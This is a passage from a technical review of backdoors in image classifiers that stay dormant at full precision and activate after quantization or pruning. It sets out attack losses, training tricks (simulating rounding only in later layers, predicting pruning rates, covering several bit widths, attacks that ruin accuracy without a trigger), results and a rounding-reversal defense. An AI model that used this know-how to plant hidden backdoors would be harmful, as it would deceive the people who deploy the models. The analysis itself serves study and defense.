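The figure of about 10 points does not hold everywhere. In the group's main comparison, 4-bit quantization cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 98.3% to 34.9% in a ResNet-18 and from 98.5% to 12.2% in an AlexNet. In both cases, coarse rounding weakened a backdoor that already worked, as general damage to a network would. None of the 40 backdoors was dormant before quantization, so the test does not directly measure how often rounding switches one on by accident. Measuring that would require adding the trigger to images, running them through clean networks,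 and comparing the labels before and after quantization. To create a backdoor by accident, rounding would have to send almost all triggered images to one particular class without affecting the clean ones, which random errors are unlikely to do.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could ruin accuracy just by making a network fragile before rounding. One of their training objectives increased the curvature of the loss, so that small changes in the weights would do more harm. Another made the network less confident in its predictions. At 8 bits neither had any real effect. Accuracy went from 82.6% to 82.4% with the first objective and from 84.4% to 84.3% with the second. At 4 bits, the high-curvature network dropped to 26.1%, below the 32.7% of the deliberate attack. Coarse rounding can therefore ruin a fragile network even when the attacker hasn't controlled the rounding errors,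 but at 8 bits the attacker has to control them.

### Reversing the rounding

If the backdoor depends on the directions of the rounding errors, reversing some of them should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this on three ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 that they had trained separately with the two-stage attack of Ma and colleagues. They determined whether standard rounding would move each weight up or down, reversed the direction for a chosen share of the weights, up to 10%, and then quantized the model. In one series of tests they chose the weights with the largest rounding errors, and in the other they chose those with the smallest.

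At 8 bits, reversing the rounding direction for the 10% of weights with the largest rounding errors cut the attack success rate to nearly zero and reduced clean accuracy much less. Reversing it for the 10% with the smallest errors weakened the backdoor less.

Reversing a weight's rounding always changes its integer by exactly one, whether the original error was large or small. Both series therefore changed the quantized network by the same amount, so the difference in outcome must come from which weights changed. This is consistent with where the weights lie in their rounding intervals. A weight near the edge of its interval may be there because training pushed it, in which case its error has a useful direction. The error of a weight near the middle has no particular direction, so reversing many such weights shifts the sums at random and the effects largely cancel.

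Reversing a weight's rounding direction also disturbs the rest of the network less when the standard rounding error is large. A weight of 26.55 steps normally rounds up to 27, an error of 0.45 steps, and rounding it down to 26 instead increases the error only slightly, to 0.55. Rounding a weight of 26.98 steps down to 26 increases the error from 0.02 steps to 0.98.

Because the experiment is an intervention, it is better evidence of cause than a correlation between errors and attack success would be. In these three models, the backdoor depended on the particular rounding directions. But a second test by Li and colleagues shows that this doesn't hold for every backdoor, because an attacker can train one to work under two opposite sets of errors. They trained a ResNet-18 with an additional objective that the backdoor should work both under standard rounding and when every weight rounds the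 opposite way. The attack success rate was 0.84% at full precision. At 8 bits, it was 100% with standard rounding and 98.57% with all directions reversed.

The importance of large errors is also less clear than the two series suggest. Li and colleagues' defense, EFRAP, learns which weights to reverse. At 8 bits, it left an attack success rate of 2.38% when it prioritized weights with large errors and 2.99% when it ignored error size. When the group removed individual neurons with errors in the top 10%, most removals affected the backdoor, but some harmed clean accuracy as well. Applying the same reversals to an ordinary backdoor would show how much of the effect is specific to dormant backdoors, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

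The results at 4 bits fluctuated more, and clean accuracy sometimes fell sharply. A 4-bit step is about 18 times as wide as an 8-bit step over the same range, so each reversal changes a weight much more. In the group's later tests, an optimizer reversed weights with no regard for clean accuracy. At 8 bits, the attack success rate fell from 99.11% to 1.41%, while accuracy fell only from 85.16% to 83.17%. At 4 bits, the success rate fell from 96.74% to 5.73%, but accuracy fell from 81.31% to 51.47%. The 4-bit result is weaker evidence for a specific cause, because almost any damage serious enough to cut accuracy by a third might also have removed the backdoor.

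### How small a change can flip a label?

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, ask how far the weights have to move before an image can change its label. Their main bound needs three quantities. The margin γ is the network's score for the true class minus the highest score of any other class. ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the weight change, meaning the square root of the sum of all squared changes. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the list of class scores can change per unit of weight change, for the image in question. A label can change only if

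γ ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖

When the weights change by ‖Δθ‖, the vector of scores changes by a length of at most L‖Δθ‖. For the label to change, the gap γ between the true class's score and a rival's has to close. For a given length of change, the gap shrinks most when the true class's score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. It then shrinks by √2 times that length, so by at most √2 L‖Δθ‖.

The bound gives the shift that rounding errors cause when they point in the worst direction. In the example with 100 weights, the activations are all 1, so L for that single sum is 10, the Euclidean length of the activation vector. Errors of half a step on every weight have a length of 0.05, and 10 × 0.05 gives 0.5, exactly the shift from fully aligned errors. Random errors have a length of about 0.029, so they could shift the sum by 0.29, but they typically shift it by only 0.03 because they almost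 never point in the worst direction. An attacker trains the model to make its rounding errors point in that direction.

Another theorem in the paper gives the exact smallest change to a single layer that produces a desired output. For one image, this change alters each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. The formula assumes that the rest of the network is locally invertible, so that the desired output determines the input to the later layers. Common components such as pooling violate this assumption, and the formula then gives only an upper limit on the smallest change. Evans and Tanner used training to search for small changes in a five-layer toy network that met the conditions. In two layers, the smallest changes they found that flipped a label had lengths of 0.110 and 0.112, compared with predicted minimums of 0.104 and 0.105.

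The compression method affects the bound only through how far it moves the weights. A compression that moves them too little can't activate a backdoor, however the model was trained. Evans and Tanner calculated the bound for one triggered image and a ResNet-18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564. With the smallest 10% of weights removed, the right-hand side of the bound was 1.61, too small for the label to change. At 11% it was 5.40, so a change became possible. The label didn't change until 17%, when the bound allowed a shift 29 times the margin.

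The guarantee depends on the value of L, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of this size. Evans and Tanner estimated it from the slope of the scores at the original weights. The slope may be steeper elsewhere, in which case the true threshold would be lower. The 10% result is therefore conditional, and it applies to only one image.

A rough calculation suggests that the bound offers no protection at 8 bits. With the margin and L of that ResNet-18, the threshold for ‖Δθ‖ is about 0.003. Even if the quantization step were only 0.0001, which would require every weight to be smaller than 0.013 in magnitude, random rounding errors on 11 million weights would have a length of about 0.1, or about thirty times the threshold. By this measure, 8-bit rounding changes a network far more than deleting the smallest tenth of its weights does. Networks without a backdoor still work after 8-bit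 rounding because their errors point in directions that do little harm to their predictions.

The theory also led Evans and Tanner to low-rank approximation, a kind of compression that earlier attacks had not used. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns and drops the weakest. The last layer of a CIFAR-10 network has ten such patterns. Evans and Tanner trained four networks with a backdoor meant to activate when some of these patterns were dropped. Keeping only eight raised the attack success rate from about 10% to between 95% and 98%.

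In this case, dropping the weakest pattern reduced a clean image's margin of 19.24 by 4.34, so its label stayed the same. A triggered image started closer to the boundary, with a margin of 8.21. The same compression reduced its margin by 16.74, almost four times as much, so its label changed.

### The 2026 replication

To check their set-up, Evans and Tanner also repeated Hong and colleagues' quantization attack. They trained clean networks for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), then for another 50 with triggers on 20% of the images and a backdoor objective for 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. They ran each experiment five times and used the original group's quantization code, so only the training was independent. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with the replication's averages rounded to one decimal. Both groups appear to include images of the target class in these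 rates, so a rate of about 10% means the trigger has almost no effect.

| Network | Hong and colleagues: 32 / 8 / 4 bits | Evans and Tanner: 32 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 9.6% / 95.9% / 94.2% | 14.8% / 91.8% / 78.2% |
| VGG-16 | 29.3% / 30.8% / 96.2% | 12.8% / 12.8% / 90.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.3% / 99.2% / 100% | 24.4% / 99.6% / 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% / 96.6% / 99.9% | 11.0% / 85.7% / 88.7% |

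The main effect clearly replicates. In three of the four networks, the backdoor's success rate jumps at 8 bits, while clean accuracy drops by little more than a percentage point. But the backdoor was not well hidden in the replicated ResNet-18, where it already worked on a noticeable share of images at full precision. The rate also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor in VGG-16 failed at 8 bits for both groups but worked at 4. On Tiny ImageNet, Hong and colleagues reached 99.4% attack success with an 8-bit VGG-16. The replication averaged 73.4% with a standard deviation of 47.5 points, so at least one run must have failed almost completely. Evans and Tanner suggest that Tiny ImageNet, with about twice as many training images, gives a network more opportunity to learn the trigger. That doesn't explain why the backdoor worked at 8 bits in the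 other three networks on CIFAR-10.

The theory only sets a minimum for the weight change and doesn't predict whether training will produce a model that exploits it. Tian and colleagues had already successfully attacked an 8-bit VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using a different training procedure and a more accurate network.

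## How did the first attack train a model for compression?

Tian and colleagues trained the full-precision model and a simulated compressed model at the same time, which makes theirs a one-stage attack. At the start of each training step, the software creates the compressed model again by compressing the current full-precision weights. It then runs a batch of images through both models, with and without the trigger, and adjusts the full-precision weights to reduce the combined error.

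### One loss with four terms

For an image x with true label y, the combined error is

loss = loss_f + α × loss_g

loss_f = (1 − β) × l(f(x), y) + β × l(f(x′), y)

loss_g = (1 − γ) × l(g(x), y) + γ × l(g(x′), t)

As before, f is the full-precision model, g the compressed one, x′ the image with the trigger and t the target class. The function l is the loss for a single output, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired label. This loss is 0.02 when the probability is 98% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

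Each of the four terms enforces one of the four conditions for a hidden backdoor. The full-precision model must predict the true label for every image, with or without the trigger. The compressed model must predict the true label for clean images and the target class for triggered ones. α sets the weight of the compressed model's terms, while β and γ set the weight of the triggered images in each model. For quantization, Tian and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = γ = 0.5, which gives all four terms equal weight.

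The two terms for triggered images conflict because they use different labels for the same picture. If f and g always gave identical outputs, a clean network might give a triggered image's true label 98% and the target class 1%, so the two errors would be 0.02 and 4.6. An ordinary backdoor would swap the two errors. Giving each label 50% would produce the lowest sum, 1.39, with each error at 0.69. Training can reduce the sum below 1.39 only by making f and g disagree, and the only difference between them is rounding. If f gives the true label 98% and g gives the target class 98%, the sum falls to 0.04.

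Training can get stuck before it reaches that point. While rounding still has little effect on triggered images, the two terms push the weights in nearly opposite directions, and at the 50% compromise the pushes almost cancel. The gradient for g is also approximate, because it comes from the straight-through estimator. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Tian and colleagues cite this approximation as one reason quantization is harder to attack than pruning.

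They also tested whether the attack needs loss_f. Without it, nothing stops f from learning the backdoor along with g, and a detector could usually distinguish the resulting full-precision ResNet-18 models from clean ones.

### Rounding the weights but not the activations

The deployer converts both weights and activations to 8 bits, but the simulated model g applies rounded weights to unrounded activations.

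Tian and colleagues did not quantize activations during training because the activation scales depend on the deployer's choice of calibration images. A backdoor that relied on one set of scales might fail with another. The journal version adds that quantizing activations as the deployer does could take too long, because the software would have to collect them from sample images and search for good scales at every training step.

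As a result, the attacker trains against an approximation of the model that the device will run. The backdoor has to survive the rounding of activations, which training does not include. It usually survived when the calibration images came from the training set, but calibration images from outside that set weakened it in several settings.

### Imitating a clean model

A model trained with this loss can have normal accuracy but still differ from a clean model in ways that might be detectable. Tian and colleagues therefore developed a second version, the distilled attack, and called the original the standard attack. Distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. The attacker first trains a clean model, c, and uses c's full list of class probabilities in place of the true labels when training f.

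These probabilities carry more information than a label. For a photo labeled "cat", the clean model might give 85% to cat, 12% to dog and the rest to other classes. If f reproduces these probabilities for many images, its boundaries between classes should resemble those of a clean model.

Ordinary training images may not reveal where the two models differ, so the attacker also creates harder ones. Starting from a training image, the software changes the pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the disagreement between f and c. It then trains f to match c on the altered images too. With x̄ and x̄′ as the altered versions of x and x′, the loss for the full-precision model becomes

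loss_f = (1 − β) × l(f(x), c(x)) + β × l(f(x′), c(x)) + (1 − β) × l(f(x̄), c(x̄)) + β × l(f(x̄′), c(x̄′))

For the triggered image x′, f learns to reproduce the clean model's output for the same picture without the trigger. This formula is from the journal version. In the April 2021 preprint, the last term applies f to x′ instead of x̄′, apparently a misprint. The loss for the compressed model stays the same, so g still learns the target class for triggered images.

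On CIFAR-10, distillation had the side effect of making some attacked models more accurate, which helped the attacker. With the standard attack, the full-precision VGG-16 reached 90.4% accuracy, 2.5 points below a clean VGG-16, and a buyer who knew the network's usual accuracy might have noticed. The distilled version reached 92.6%, close to the clean model's 92.9%. ResNet-18 improved from 92.4% to 93.7%, while MobileNet hardly changed. Distillation made the released model harder to detect in some settings and easier in others.

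### Results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

Tian and colleagues attacked VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The trigger was a white square. They quantized every layer of each finished model with PyTorch's 8-bit converter for ARM processors, the type found in phones. During training, they simulated quantization in all layers of VGG-16 but only in the later layers of the other two networks. They also removed the bias terms (constants added to each filter's output) from VGG-16's convolutional layers, because PyTorch's quantization-aware training tool did not support them. Clean models with and without these terms differed in accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

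For each combination of network and dataset, the researchers trained five backdoored models, each with a different target class. They also trained ten clean models for comparison. The table shows the averages for the distilled attack in percent, with standard deviations after the ± signs where results for triggered images varied between runs.

| Dataset and network | Clean model: accuracy | Full precision: clean accuracy | Full precision: triggered accuracy | 8-bit: clean accuracy | 8-bit: triggered accuracy | 8-bit: attack success |
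|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 10.3 ± 0.1 | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 26.9 ± 31.4 | 80.0 ± 37.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 92.6 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 10.2 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 13.9 ± 19.2 | 88.1 ± 19.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 2.3 ± 1.5 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
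| GTSRB, MobileNet | 97.6 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 27.9 ± 30.7 | 73.9 ± 31.9 |

The attack met three of its four conditions in every setting. The full-precision models were at most 0.7 points less accurate than clean ones, and quantization reduced accuracy by at most another 0.5 points. The trigger lowered the full-precision models' accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Some of that loss may be unrelated to the backdoor, since the trigger is a white square that hides part of the picture.

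The remaining condition, that the trigger works on the quantized model, was met less consistently. The attack success rate was above 99% in three settings and averaged between 73.9% and 88.1% in the other three. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 90% "in most settings", which is true of the quantization and pruning results combined but of only half of these six settings.

### What a deviation of 37.2 points means

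In "80.0 ± 37.2", the second number is the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so five runs averaging 80% can spread this widely only if at least one of them scored very low. Readers often misread the figure as meaning that most runs fell between about 43% and 117%.

If five success rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 37.2 percentage points, the lowest must be below 15% and the other four must average at least 96%. This holds whether the researchers divided by five or by four when calculating the deviation. So the attack worked almost perfectly in about four runs and failed in one, and none of the five models may have had a success rate near 80%.

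Accuracy on triggered images averaged 26.9% with a standard deviation of 31.4, which is what four runs at about 11% and one at about 90% would produce. In the failed run, then, the quantized model still labeled most triggered images correctly, so the backdoor had stayed dormant and quantization had not damaged the network.

The experiment can't show why that run failed. The target class may have been hard to attack, or the training may have started from unlucky random weights. Every run had a different target class, so the researchers would have needed several runs for each class to separate these explanations.

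### Different figures in the preprint and the journal

Because the results varied so much, Tian and colleagues increased the number of distilled quantization runs to ten per setting for the journal version and added medians. The table compares the attack success rates of both versions. The standard attack's figures, from five runs per setting, are the same in the preprint and the journal.

| Dataset and network | Standard attack | Distilled, preprint (5 runs) | Distilled, journal (10 runs) | Journal median |
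|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 89.7 ± 29.9 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.1 ± 1.3 | 80.0 ± 37.2 | 88.4 ± 27.8 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 98.4 ± 2.6 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.7 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 88.1 ± 19.8 | 87.3 ± 17.7 | 97.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.9 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 96.6 ± 6.5 | 73.9 ± 31.9 | 82.7 ± 26.9 | 99.7 |

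Ma and colleagues criticize one-stage training as unstable. They quote 88.4% with a deviation of 27.8 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a worst case of 82.7% for MobileNet on GTSRB. These figures come from the journal version; the preprint has 80.0% with a deviation of 37.2, and 73.9%.

All of these figures describe the distilled attack. The standard attack, which uses the plain four-term loss, had an average success rate of at least 96.6% in every setting. Tian and colleagues call its success rates "slightly higher", which understates the gap for MobileNet on GTSRB, almost 23 points in the preprint. Much of the instability in the published results therefore appeared only when the attackers also trained f to imitate a clean model.

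For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the preprint reported five perfect results, but with the additional runs in the journal version, the average is ten points lower. The new figures are consistent with nine runs at 99.7% and one at zero, so five perfect results did not guarantee that the attack would always work. The median is still 99.8%, and it is at least 97.9% in every setting, so a typical run succeeded even where the average was poor.

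An attacker needs only one working model, so they can train several candidates, quantize each one, test the trigger and publish the best. Tian and colleagues mention this option when they discuss the limits of their attack. Failed runs use up the attacker's computing time, but they don't protect the deployer.

### Simulating quantization only in the later layers

Tian and colleagues found that simulating quantization in every layer during training often made the backdoor less effective in ResNet-18 and MobileNet, even though the deployer quantizes the whole network. Using the standard attack, they compared training that rounded the simulated model's weights in every layer with training that began rounding at the fourth group of blocks in ResNet-18 and at the fifth block in MobileNet. In both cases, PyTorch converted all layers after training. The table gives the attack success rates.

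| Dataset and network | Simulated in all layers | Simulated in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.3 ± 46.6 | 99.1 ± 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 79.0 ± 39.1 | 98.4 ± 2.6 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 48.8 ± 44.5 | 96.6 ± 6.5 |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average and deviation in the middle column are about what two successful and three failed runs would give. When quantization was simulated only in the later layers, all five runs came close to 100%. ResNet-18 on GTSRB did equally well either way, and VGG-16 succeeded with quantization simulated in all layers, so the restriction isn't always necessary.

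This result is surprising, since a simulation that omits the early layers is a less accurate copy of what the deployer will run. Tian and colleagues don't explain it, but the structure of the loss suggests a reason. When the early layers are identical in f and g, both models pass the same values to the later layers for a given image, so training only has to make the later layers respond differently. If every layer has rounded weights, the inputs to the later layers also differ between f and g and keep shifting as the weights change, and the errors of the straight-through estimator can build up.

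The restriction still leaves the attacker plenty of weights, because the fourth group of blocks in ResNet-18 contains about 8.4 million of the network's 11 million weights and has the largest filters. When the deployer later rounds the early layers as well, the rounding adds errors that the attacker did not plan, but the high success rates in the right-hand column suggest that these errors do the backdoor little harm.

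### Pruning

Tian and colleagues used the same loss, with g as the pruned network, to hide a backdoor that pruning activates. The pruning method sums the absolute values of the weights in each filter and removes the filters with the smallest sums.

The attacker must know how many filters each layer will lose. The deployer usually chooses only an overall pruning rate, for example 0.3 to remove 30% of the network, and an automatic tool divides it among the layers. Tian and colleagues used a tool from NNI, a Microsoft toolkit, which tests different divisions and measures the pruned network's accuracy on sample images. The resulting division depends on the model, but the attacker needs the layer rates before the model exists. Running the tool at every training step would take too long, since each run lasts tens of seconds.

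The attacker gets around this by predicting the pruning rate for each layer. They train a clean network of the same design, let the tool prune it at the expected overall rate, and record each layer's rate. They then train the backdoored model with those rates. If the tool prunes the finished model differently, the attacker trains another model with the new rates and repeats this until the rates match. They are not guaranteed to match, but the first prediction was usually close enough. The exception was the standard attack on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, where repeating the process raised the success rate from 73.1% to 98.2%.

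At a pruning rate of 0.3, the distilled attack reached these success rates, averaged over five runs:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.5 ± 8.3 | 92.8 ± 6.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 96.8 ± 1.5 | 99.4 ± 0.3 |
| MobileNet | 91.0 ± 8.9 | 99.2 ± 0.2 |

The pruned VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 lost about four points of clean accuracy, and the other networks lost at most 2.3 points. These losses were larger than with quantization but within the range that deployers expect from pruning. Before pruning, all six models labeled triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones.

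The pruning attack's success rates varied much less than those of the distilled quantization attack. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the larger difference between the two models, f and g. Removing a filter deletes all of its weights, while 8-bit rounding shifts them slightly, so pruning makes it easier for the attacker to make the two models behave differently. Pruning also doesn't involve rounding, so the training gradient doesn't depend on the straight-through estimator.

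Tian and colleagues describe one detail of the pruning setup inconsistently. They set γ to 0.9 and explain that this prioritizes ordinary accuracy, because the backdoor is easier to learn. In their formula, however, γ is the weight of the triggered images, so 0.9 would prioritize the backdoor. Either the formula or the explanation has the weights reversed, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the published code.

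An attacker who doesn't know the overall pruning rate can train for a range of rates. For rates between 0.3 and 0.5, the software created three pruned copies of the model at each step, using the lowest rate, the highest rate and a random rate in between, and averaged their losses. To find the range for each layer, the attacker pruned a clean network at both overall rates. The attack success rate stayed above 89% across the range, except for VGG-16 on GTSRB, where it fell to 65% at a pruning rate of 0.3. When models were trained only for a rate of 0.3, the attack worked well at that rate, but in many of them it quickly became less effective at other rates.

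These pruning results also assume that the deployer doesn't train the network further. Automatic pruning tools often retrain a network briefly to recover lost accuracy, which would change the weights the attacker chose. Tian and colleagues excluded this step because a deployer who downloads a model may not have the full training set.

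## Can one model carry a backdoor for several bit widths?

Tian and colleagues could prepare a model for a range of pruning rates, but they prepared their quantized models only for 8 bits. Someone deploying a model on a smaller chip may choose 4 bits. Hong and colleagues wanted the backdoor in a single released model to work at several bit widths, so they summed the attacker's loss over all of those widths.

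Preparing a backdoor for several bit widths is harder than preparing one for 8 bits alone, because each bit width rounds the same weight differently. For example, the earlier weight of 0.537, in a layer whose largest weight is 2.54, becomes 0.540 at 8 bits, 0.524 at 7, 0.574 at 6, 0.508 at 5 and 0.363 at 4. Rounding raises it at 8 and 6 bits and lowers it at the other three, so an error that helps the backdoor at 8 bits may work against it at 4. The released model lies in one box of the 8-bit grid and in one much larger box of the 4-bit grid, and the networks at the centers of both boxes must have the backdoor. But with millions of weights, the errors at each bit width only need to favor the backdoor slightly.

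### Adding up the loss

At each training step, the software runs a batch of images through the full-precision model f. It also runs them through a simulated quantized model g_b for every bit width b in a chosen set, for example 8, 7, 6 and 5 bits. For the backdoor, the loss is

loss = l(f(x), y) + λ × Σ_b ( α × l(f(x′), y) + β × l(g_b(x′), t) )

The first term trains f to label clean images correctly. Inside the sum, the α term trains f to label triggered images correctly, and the β term trains each quantized model to put them in the target class. (α and β have different roles in the loss of Tian and colleagues.) The α term is the same for every bit width, but because it is inside the sum, it is added once for each. Adding more bit widths therefore doesn't change the balance between the α and β terms.

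Unlike the loss of Tian and colleagues, this formula has no term that trains the quantized models to label clean images correctly, which is one of the four conditions for a hidden backdoor. A quantized model that put every image in the target class would satisfy the β term perfectly. Training has to rely on f and g_b having almost the same weights, so that f's accuracy carries over to g_b.

Evans and Tanner included the missing term in their replication, where they trained for 8 and 4 bits. At 4 bits, their CIFAR-10 models were more accurate than those of Hong and colleagues for VGG-16 (83.9% against 81.6%) and MobileNetV2 (86.3% against 79.8%), but less accurate for ResNet-18 (86.2% against 88.6%). The comparison doesn't show that the term matters much, though the two groups' training also differed in other ways.

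### Results at 8 and 4 bits

Hong and colleagues trained clean networks for 200 epochs and then retrained them for 50 epochs with the backdoor loss. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 8 by 8 on Tiny ImageNet, which is 1.6% of the image in both cases. As a control, they retrained the same clean networks with an ordinary backdoor, using a training set in which 20% of the images carried the trigger.

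Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent. A fully dormant backdoor would have an attack success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Backdoor | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Ordinary | 83.8 / 96.2 | 83.7 / 96.1 | 72.7 / 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Quantization-conditioned | 85.7 / 29.3 | 85.7 / 30.8 | 81.6 / 96.2 |
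| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 91.7 / 98.3 | 91.5 / 97.5 | 75.4 / 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Quantization-conditioned | 93.3 / 11.3 | 91.4 / 99.2 | 88.6 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 88.9 / 97.7 | 70.8 / 99.5 | 15.2 / 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Quantization-conditioned | 92.3 / 9.2 | 91.2 / 96.6 | 79.8 / 99.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | Ordinary | 40.3 / 99.6 | 40.2 / 99.6 | 29.5 / 95.9 |
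| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | Quantization-conditioned | 42.1 / 0.4 | 39.9 / 99.4 | 34.5 / 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 55.8 / 99.4 | 55.6 / 99.4 | 45.2 / 4.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Quantization-conditioned | 55.8 / 22.1 | 53.7 / 94.2 | 49.1 / 98.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 39.9 / 98.9 | 39.0 / 97.9 | 1.9 / 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | Quantization-conditioned | 41.5 / 0.4 | 40.5 / 96.8 | 14.8 / 97.1 |

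One model can carry a backdoor for both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. The trigger worked on more than 94% of images at 8 bits in five of the six settings, and on more than 96% at 4 bits in all six.

The backdoor was not well hidden before quantization in two models, the VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet. At full precision, the ResNet-18 already put 22.1% of triggered images in the target class, compared with the 0.5% expected from a dormant backdoor. A tester who knew the trigger would have detected the backdoor in both models.

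In the five settings where Hong and colleagues' backdoor worked at 8 bits, the conversion lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points, while their clean networks lost at most 0.7. Their claim that the backdoor causes no loss of accuracy in any of these cases is therefore slightly too generous, though few deployers would reject a model over two points.

An attacker who expects a model to be converted to 4 bits has a reason to simulate the conversion during training, even if nobody will inspect the full-precision model. Rounding to 4 bits weakened several ordinary backdoors, including both in ResNet-18, while the backdoors trained for quantization had success rates of 100% and 98.8% in the same network. Evans and Tanner's control models support this too. They contained an ordinary backdoor trained to work at 32, 8 and 4 bits together, and in ResNet-18 it still succeeded on 99.9% of triggered CIFAR-10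 images at 4 bits.

### Why did VGG-16 fail at 8 bits?

On CIFAR-10, converting VGG-16 to 8 bits left the trigger's success rate at about 30%. Only 4-bit conversion activated the backdoor.

The two rates are similar, which suggests that training got stuck at a compromise between the true label and the target class, as can happen when rounding has little effect on triggered images. The two rates also matched in Evans and Tanner's replication, but at 12.8%, so the compromise there favored the true label. Their five runs differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so a bad starting point probably doesn't explain the result.

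Rounding to 8 bits is coarse enough to change this network. With a different loss, Hong and colleagues used it to cut the accuracy of a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 from 82.5% to 19.4%. Tian and colleagues, who trained for 8 bits alone, also succeeded with a VGG-16 on the same dataset, but their VGG-16 was more accurate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training for several bit widths.

Yang and colleagues reran the attack in 2026 on VGG-13, a shallower relative of VGG-16, and got the opposite pattern. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered images at 8 bits. But Yang and colleagues could not train VGG-13 to a reasonable accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, where Hong and colleagues had succeeded with VGG-16. Yang and colleagues may also have trained a separate model for each bit width, in which case each VGG-13 had the easier task of working at only one. Their backdoored ResNet-18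 for CIFAR-10 was more accurate at 4 bits (92.7%) than at 8 (90.2%), which would be odd for two conversions of the same model.

These results suggest a limit of the training procedure rather than immunity in the network. A larger weight on the 8-bit loss might have been enough for VGG-16. Hong and colleagues varied β only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduced the success rate from 99.2% to 85.9% at 8 bits but left it at 100% at 4 bits. The backdoor evidently needs a larger loss weight at 8 bits, where the rounding is finer.

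### The price of 4 bits

A backdoor that works only at 4 bits threatens only deployers who accept 4-bit accuracy. With the simple rounding in these experiments, that accuracy was poor even for clean networks:

| Dataset and network | Clean, 32 bits | Clean, 4 bits | Backdoored, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.6% | 84.7% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 92.6% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
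| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 43.0% | 32.4% | 34.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 57.5% | 44.5% | 49.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 42.4% | 2.0% | 14.8% |

A deployer who saw a clean VGG-16 lose 13.5 points would probably go back to 8 bits, where this backdoor stays as it was. Nobody would ship the MobileNetV2 for Tiny ImageNet at 14.8% accuracy, so its 97.1% attack success rate has little practical meaning. Yang and colleagues saw the same weakness in their rerun, where their backdoored MobileNetV2 dropped to 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 18.6% on Tiny ImageNet at 4 bits. More careful 4-bit converters preserve more accuracy, and some also weaken the backdoor.

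In all six settings, the backdoored network was more accurate at 4 bits than the clean one. This is probably because the attacker's training simulates rounding of the weights, as quantization-aware training does to make clean networks more robust. A fairer comparison would be with a clean network trained that way. But in these experiments, a deployer who tried several downloaded models at 4 bits and kept the most accurate would have picked the backdoored one.

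### Harm without a trigger

The same framework can cause failures that need no trigger. To destroy a model's accuracy, Hong and colleagues trained with

loss = l(f(x), y) + λ × Σ_b (c − l(g_b(x), y))²

Here c is the error that the attacker wants the quantized models to make on ordinary images. Hong and colleagues call it α and set it to 5, which corresponds to giving the true label a probability of 0.7%. On CIFAR-10 that is much worse than guessing, since ten equal probabilities would produce an error of 2.3. The square gives training a fixed target. If the loss rewarded larger errors instead, training could keep increasing them without limit and fail to keep the full-precision model accurate.

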